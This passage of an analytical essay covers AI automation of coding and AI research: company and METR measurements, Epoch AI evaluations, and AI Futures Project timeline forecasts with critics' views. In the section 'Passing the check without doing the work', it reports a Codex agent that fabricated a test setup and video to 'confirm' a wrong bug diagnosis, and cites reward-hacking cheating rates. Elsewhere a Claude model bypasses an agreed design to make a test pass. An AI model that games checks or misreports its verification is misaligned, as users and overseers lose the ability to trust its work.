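which is 1.3 when f is about 36%. On that assumption the two figures fit together even if all the code was good. Making the coding instantaneous would raise output by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and get it to users. A company could therefore have an SC and still find that its products improve at a fairly modest pace. For the Automated Coder (AC) milestone, the agents would also have to take over whatever part of the other 64% its engineers do now.

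### Research inside AI companies

The SC and AC milestones are both about AI companies, and OpenAI has published figures on how well agents do there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

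The intern is unreliable, according to a second report that OpenAI published in November under the same main title. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, although they could do some tasks lasting days. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

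Researchers chose which tasks to give the agents, which can distort the rate in either direction. They probably keep the tasks agents are least likely to complete, which raises the rate. But as agents improve, people trust them with harder work, which holds the rate down. OpenAI, which measured the rate, also sells these agents.

Success varied widely by type of task. Agents managed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Ease of checking doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a computer can check inference code fairly easily by confirming that it gives the same answers as before and measuring its speed. The difficulty may come from specialised hardware, or from a large private codebase unlike most public code.

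Agents can do better than experts when researchers give them a codebase and a score to beat. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers took the code from 48 published computer science papers, deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution, and gave agents five hours without the internet to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28. It may have read some of the papers in training, but reproducing their methods wouldn't have been enough. However, the original researchers had already found the right problem and built everything around the missing piece.

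Epoch AI removed most of that help. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it gave six models tasks from its own research and had people grade the results against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

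The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This preference matters for the review method in the Bun port. A second copy of Claude can find a memory error because whether the memory has already been freed is a matter of fact. If both copies rate the same mediocre plan highly, a second review won't help. Epoch AI's grades depend on its staff's taste, but the quality of much research also depends on taste.

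METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) starts instead with how fast Anthropic's models are improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and took no payment except free use of its models. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks were rising 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When they included models from other developers, the figure was 1.4.

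METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If the effects of the different causes add together, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that reinforcement learning can reward directly. It supports the view that AI already does a valuable share of the work at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how well Anthropic would do without its engineers, which is what the AC milestone concerns.

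### Goals that nobody has written down

In late 2025, Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said it had written all of his contributions to its own code over the previous 30 days. Some programmers concluded that superhuman coders had arrived, since one of the people best placed to judge found it quicker to let the model write. A sceptic asked whether an editor that can rename a variable in a thousand places is better at coding than the person using it. Cherny works for the company that sells Claude Code, but people can accept his account and still disagree about what it shows, because he was still deciding what the code should do.

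In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang explains why those decisions are hard to hand over. Suppose you ask an agent for a command-line calculator. If it also built automated tests, a crash reporter and usage tracking, you would be annoyed. But if you planned to release the calculator to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The request is the same in both cases, and a senior engineer is expected to find out which one applies.

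Someone could write all the background into the prompt, but would have to repeat this for every project. An agent could collect the background itself by reading documents and asking people. Or it could learn on the job as employees do, though even then it could learn what happens when a feature reaches customers only after one is released. ezyang expects the steady growth in METR's task lengths to end once the software around a model can no longer supply the context the work requires.

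Around the time of Cherny's statement, for example, an engineer wanted a program to resume where it had left off after losing its connection to a server. Claude Opus 4.5 kept proposing to fetch the latest state as soon as the connection returned, which would miss the result of any job still running. The engineer worked out that the request should go in the server's queue behind that job. Claude wrote this correctly into its plan but did not implement it. When a test failed, it made the program fetch the state after every job, which fixed the failure but ignored the design. Claude corrected this after being reminded to reread the plan. Models have improved a lot since then, but code that takes this kind of shortcut can still pass its tests.

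An engineer who used to work for the chip designer Centaur argues in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that good enough testing can replace human review altogether. Centaur didn't review code by default. About 1,000 computers constantly generated and ran new tests, and the company shipped less than one significant bug a year. The engineer is comfortable releasing agents' code unread if it is tested this way, and points out that most companies that insist on review ship far more bugs than Centaur did.

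But the engineer also finds that models write bad tests unless someone steers them. Em Chu, who works on compilers, says their tests are usually "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review." The engineer hasn't managed to build a system of agents that keeps improving software without outside feedback, such as a person's guidance or users' complaints. People familiar with the industry suggested that models are bad at writing tests because they learn skills in practice environments that companies build, and too few of these cover test-writing. If so, more environments might fix this weakness fairly soon. The explanation would also fit Ord's suspicion that reinforcement learning improves models mainly at what they practise.

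Design is harder to practise, because a bad design may cause trouble only when somebody tries to extend the program a year later. None of the evidence on rewrites covers a period that long. Sumner published his account eight weeks after merging the new code, and most of the design was old. In principle, testers could take a project whose history they know and have an agent write the program to its original requirements. They could then ask the agent to add the features that users requested over the next three years, and measure how much of the first version had to change. The agent might remember how the real project turned out, and the runs would be expensive, but the result would be better evidence of design judgement than a merge decision is.

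### Passing the check without doing the work

The engineer from Centaur also describes asking OpenAI's Codex agent to find which change had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said it had confirmed the answer with a test. When the engineer asked for proof, it produced a video showing the feature working before the change and failing afterwards. The engineer then tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser set-up to produce the failure.

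Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward can teach a model to cheat on tests, just as it can teach it to prefer quick patches to proper fixes. If writing the expected outputs straight into the program passes the tests more often than an honest attempt does, training reinforces the cheating once the model tries it often enough. A model that only imitated programmers would seldom cheat this way, because published code rarely does.

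In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for a range of models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

The high rates suggest that models trained to pass checks can learn to do so without doing the work, but they don't prove it, because Gray Swan compared finished products rather than the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The low rates suggest that developers can largely prevent such cheating by closing loopholes in the practice tasks or penalising it when they find it. A model that cheats less isn't necessarily better at the work. Astra cheated least, but Epoch AI's graders rated its research well below Fable's.

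Even a low rate of cheating would produce many cases at the scale that the SC milestone describes. At a company with 100 engineers, the required 3,000 agents would complete 90,000 eight-hour jobs in a working day. At Astra's rate, about 720 of those would involve cheating. The real number could be much lower, because ordinary work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios, but the company would still have to find those jobs, and most of them would pass the tests.

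## Forecasts of a superhuman coder and how they have fared

Forecasters usually predict when a superhuman coder (SC) will arrive by extending a trend and estimating how far it still has to go. The AI Futures Project has published such forecasts since April 2025, when it released *AI 2027*, and has moved its dates by years, first later and then earlier. Other forecasters have criticised its methods, and enough time has passed to check some of the predictions on each side.

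### Extending a trend

The simplest method extends the trend in METR's time horizons. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and assumed that this horizon would double every four and a half months. They also guessed the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's middle estimate was a month and a half, while Lifland's was ten years because he thought a given horizon on METR's tasks showed much less ability than the same horizon on real projects timed with the best engineers.

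Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. If each takes four and a half months, the SC arrives in spring 2031. But someone who can manage a one-month project can usually manage a two-month one, so later doublings may take less progress. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the SC arrives in spring 2028. On that assumption the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, so models would meet any horizon requirement by the end of 2028. Lifland thought constant and shrinking doubling times equally likely.

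Their other method first estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, which was 2026 according to the trend. It then adds time for the gaps between mastering that test and being a superhuman coder.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave most weight to a newer measure called uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast, that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when the Automated Coder (AC) arrived. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

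log₂(19 / 1) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028. Changing one assumption at a time gives these dates:

| Changed assumption | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The AC needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Uplift minus 1 doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

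The uplift of 4 is the average Anthropic's employees reported in an April 2026 survey, and it is probably an overestimate. The 1.04 figure is the low end of a METR study, which METR thought was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The forecast date therefore moves by about two and a half years depending on how much AI helps engineers now, which better studies could settle. The uplift an AC would need is harder to know, but it affects the date much less than the required horizon does in the older method.

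### How the dates moved

The year in the scenario's title came from its authors' early impressions. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that when they began writing in 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could do all human work was 2027. Kokotajlo thought that models were good at most things except long tasks, and that companies therefore mainly had to train them on those. By publication his median had moved to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, but he still thought 2027 was the most likely year. The median is later than the most likely year because a delay could last decades. In August 2026, for example, Lifland's median for the AC was January 2030, but he gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070.

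In April 2025, Lifland's median for the SC was 2030. The group later switched to the AC, a somewhat easier milestone:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the AC | Lifland's median for the AC |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December 2025 dates came from a new model, which put the SC three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project attributes more of the change in its views to better modelling than to new evidence about AI. About two years of the difference came from expecting less help from AI before the SC arrives. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, and another from expecting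 slower growth in computing power and staff. Several newspapers covered the change, and AI Futures Project said in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that their reports contained substantial errors.

In April 2026, both medians moved about a year and a half earlier. METR's newer results suggested that time horizons were doubling about every four months, rather than the five and a half that AI Futures Project had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

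By August, Kokotajlo had set the requirements for an AC in three ways, using time horizons, uplift and the revenue of AI companies. He was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate measurements. Lifland kept a later date to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar allowance in 2025, choosing 2030 when the old model gave December 2028, and he thinks that was right.

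In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI researchers alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All six authors now expect it in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

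The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which the group takes to mean that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. The group tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also kept only the simulations from its existing model that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, and their median was February 2027.

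This is a large change to base on one estimate. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence. Lifland and colleagues also accept that their model was wrong but haven't settled why. Keeping the few simulations that fit the new figure doesn't correct the model, so the February date deserves less trust than the simpler extrapolations. Those don't allow for AI speeding up research further, though, so their dates could be too late.

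### Reasons to expect a later date

FutureSearch, which helped produce the April 2025 forecast, put its median for the superhuman coder at 2033. It estimated that handling longer tasks would take about 13 months of progress, slightly less than Jurkovic's 16 and Lifland's 18. Its estimates for all the other gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder add up to about 62 months, compared with 17 for Jurkovic and 25 for Lifland.

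Schwarz gives several reasons for this besides the lack of feedback on long projects. He thinks a 20,000-line change differs in kind from a small one, so a trend in small changes is a poor guide to large ones. FutureSearch also expected the cost of running a model to fall about tenfold a year, while the others relied on an estimate of about fiftyfold. He also says that a team of agents has to agree on an approach, divide the work and fit the results together.

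The doubt about large codebases has held up worst, given the size of the Bun port. But the agents in that project had thorough tests to work against, so the port is barely relevant to FutureSearch's main concern, work without such feedback. That concern still looks justified, since no model met Epoch AI's standard on tasks from its own research.

Thomas Kwa of METR objects that the AI Futures Project's model depends too much on one assumption, which is how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, he points out that the automated coder could arrive in 2028 or 2049 depending on this rate. He doubts that anyone can estimate it reliably, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

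Kwa's own model has eight parameters instead of 33 and doesn't use time horizons. It follows f, the share of AI research and development that AI can do, and assumes that people limit the speed of the rest:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

When AI does half the work, research staff are twice as productive, and at 99% they are 100 times as productive. AI's share of the work rises from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95%, 98% and 99%. Each step takes the same proportional gain in effective compute (computing power combined with software efficiency), about 17-fold in the middle of Kwa's range. He assumes effective compute was growing about 13-fold a year in early 2026, so a step would take a little over a year. At that rate, if AI did half the work at the start of 2026, it would do 99% by early 2031. In the full model, growth in computing power slows after 2029 and improvements get harder to find, and the median forecast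 is 2032.

Kwa chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never does quite all of the work, and still expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. So the critics' dates are only a few years later than those of the AI Futures Project. That group now shares his complaint. In August it called the disagreement about how time horizons will grow a huge weakness of its original method, and gave this as one reason for switching to uplift.

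In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examined a stronger claim, Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Such an AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and do weeks of work unaided. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, gave this about a 6% chance and worked out what would have to happen first. By June 2026, AI would have to usually complete tasks that take an engineer two weeks. By September, it would have to usually complete tasks that take many months and make engineers about five times as fast. By December, it would have to do all research engineering.

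The task lengths are far ahead of what OpenAI has reported. In October, its agents completed fewer than half of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. The speed-up is harder to judge. In August, Kokotajlo estimated that it was only twofold. But if METR is right about Anthropic, the company's staff must be getting much more help than that, because research speeds up less than their own work does when experiments still have to wait for computing power.

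Redwood Research was right to doubt the schedule, but progress was faster than the trend it relied on. It expected models to reach an 80% success rate on METR's three-hour tasks by the end of 2026, and they did so in April.

### What forecasters got wrong

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that most forecasters had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most, along with the public. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

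Todd's forecasts were more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro to be 23% at the end of 2026, but it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. He expected 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but models reached 94% in September. His forecast that METR's 80% time horizon would reach six hours by the end of the year was better, and seemed on track.

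He gives two reasons for his errors. He couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small, even though a steady exponential trend takes as long to produce it as a rise from 10% to 20%. Forecasts over shorter periods were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. However, forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 points.

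*AI 2027* is one of the few forecasts that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on its measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as forecast, and later raised the estimate to 75%. This average combines very different measures. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, while the best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5% instead of 85%. Faults that OpenAI later found in that test may explain part of the shortfall. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, was well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters decided that they had overestimated its starting level. Uplift matters more than revenue for predicting an automated coder (AC), so the 75% figure may overstate how well the scenario forecast progress in coding.

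### What the sceptics predicted

In March 2025, Thane Ruthenis's *A Bear Case* predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to general AI. He expected models trained with reinforcement learning to be reliable in fixed settings and to fail outside them. He wrote that coding agents broke down once a codebase became complex enough, and he didn't expect the current approach to produce engineers that work alone and are ten times as productive as a person.

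His predictions about coding have a mixed record. Agents have since done large projects in complex codebases, and GPT-6 Astra learned the hidden rules of ARC-AGI-3's private games, which suggests that models can succeed in unfamiliar settings. But models still do much worse on research tasks without clear checks, as he expected. His prediction about engineers can't be judged yet because it runs into the 2030s.

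His predictions about originality were less accurate. He expected reports of AI producing innovations by itself to turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is neither, since a computer has checked it and an expert found its central construction new. His more limited claim that AI wouldn't cause paradigm shifts, even in fields like mathematics, has held up so far. Xie's survey of OpenAI's results found no new theory of that kind.

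Ruthenis also wrote in advance that if AI solved mathematics, he wouldn't know what followed, and the rest of his predictions might fail. He didn't define "solved", but hundreds of AI results on open problems come close enough to weaken his whole forecast by his own standard. Few people forecast AI's progress in mathematics better. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

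Ruthenis mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but the best score at that point was still 40%. His forecast was consistent with his scepticism because he thought high scores showed little about general ability.

Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that the research AI companies were then doing would lead to general AI by 2030. Nobody can score this forecast yet, and one outcome will never fully settle how good it was. If general AI arrives by then, someone who gave it 50% will have assigned it more than 12 times the probability he did. If it doesn't, he will have assigned that outcome about twice the probability they did. A superhuman coder wouldn't refute him either, because a system could do all of an AI company's coding and still lack the general intelligence he has in mind. The new construction in the Unique Games proof more directly challenges his view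 that training doesn't teach discovery.

### Whether the same ability drives old and new tasks

A trend in past tasks predicts success on new ones only if the same ability drives both. Lifland and Jurkovic noted in 2025 that models had relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do when solving tasks. They therefore thought that two-month tasks, which are only slightly harder than one-month tasks for a person, might be more than slightly harder for a model.

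There is some evidence that models are much better at software tasks that are easy to check than at others. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Redwood had expected them to be four times longer. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons are two or three times shorter than on METR's. A model might therefore manage jobs 40 to 60 times longer when they are easy to check than when they are picked at random from that work. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would produce this pattern, since it gives models the most practice where checking is easy.

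However, the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary company work doesn't seem to be growing quickly. If it stays at a factor of two or three and horizons double every four months, ordinary work is only four to six months behind. That is a good reason to take the trend seriously for typical tasks, but a weaker reason to expect an SC soon, because the average can keep rising while models still fail at a few kinds of task that an SC must also do.

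Measuring uplift avoids part of this problem, because it covers real work. But if AI does half of an engineer's work almost instantly and none of the rest, uplift is 2, and to reach 20, AI has to do 95%. If a tenth of the work depends on an ability that isn't improving, such as judging whether a design will last, uplift can never exceed 10. This limit wouldn't be visible in the early trend, because uplift would still rise from 2 to 5 as AI's share of the work grew from 50% to 80%. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead similarly thinks that models' technical skill may improve faster than their reasoning about what is true and their willingness to do what people intend, and that uplift could then grow more slowly once those become the limit. Partly for such reasons, he cut his model's 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 to 60%.
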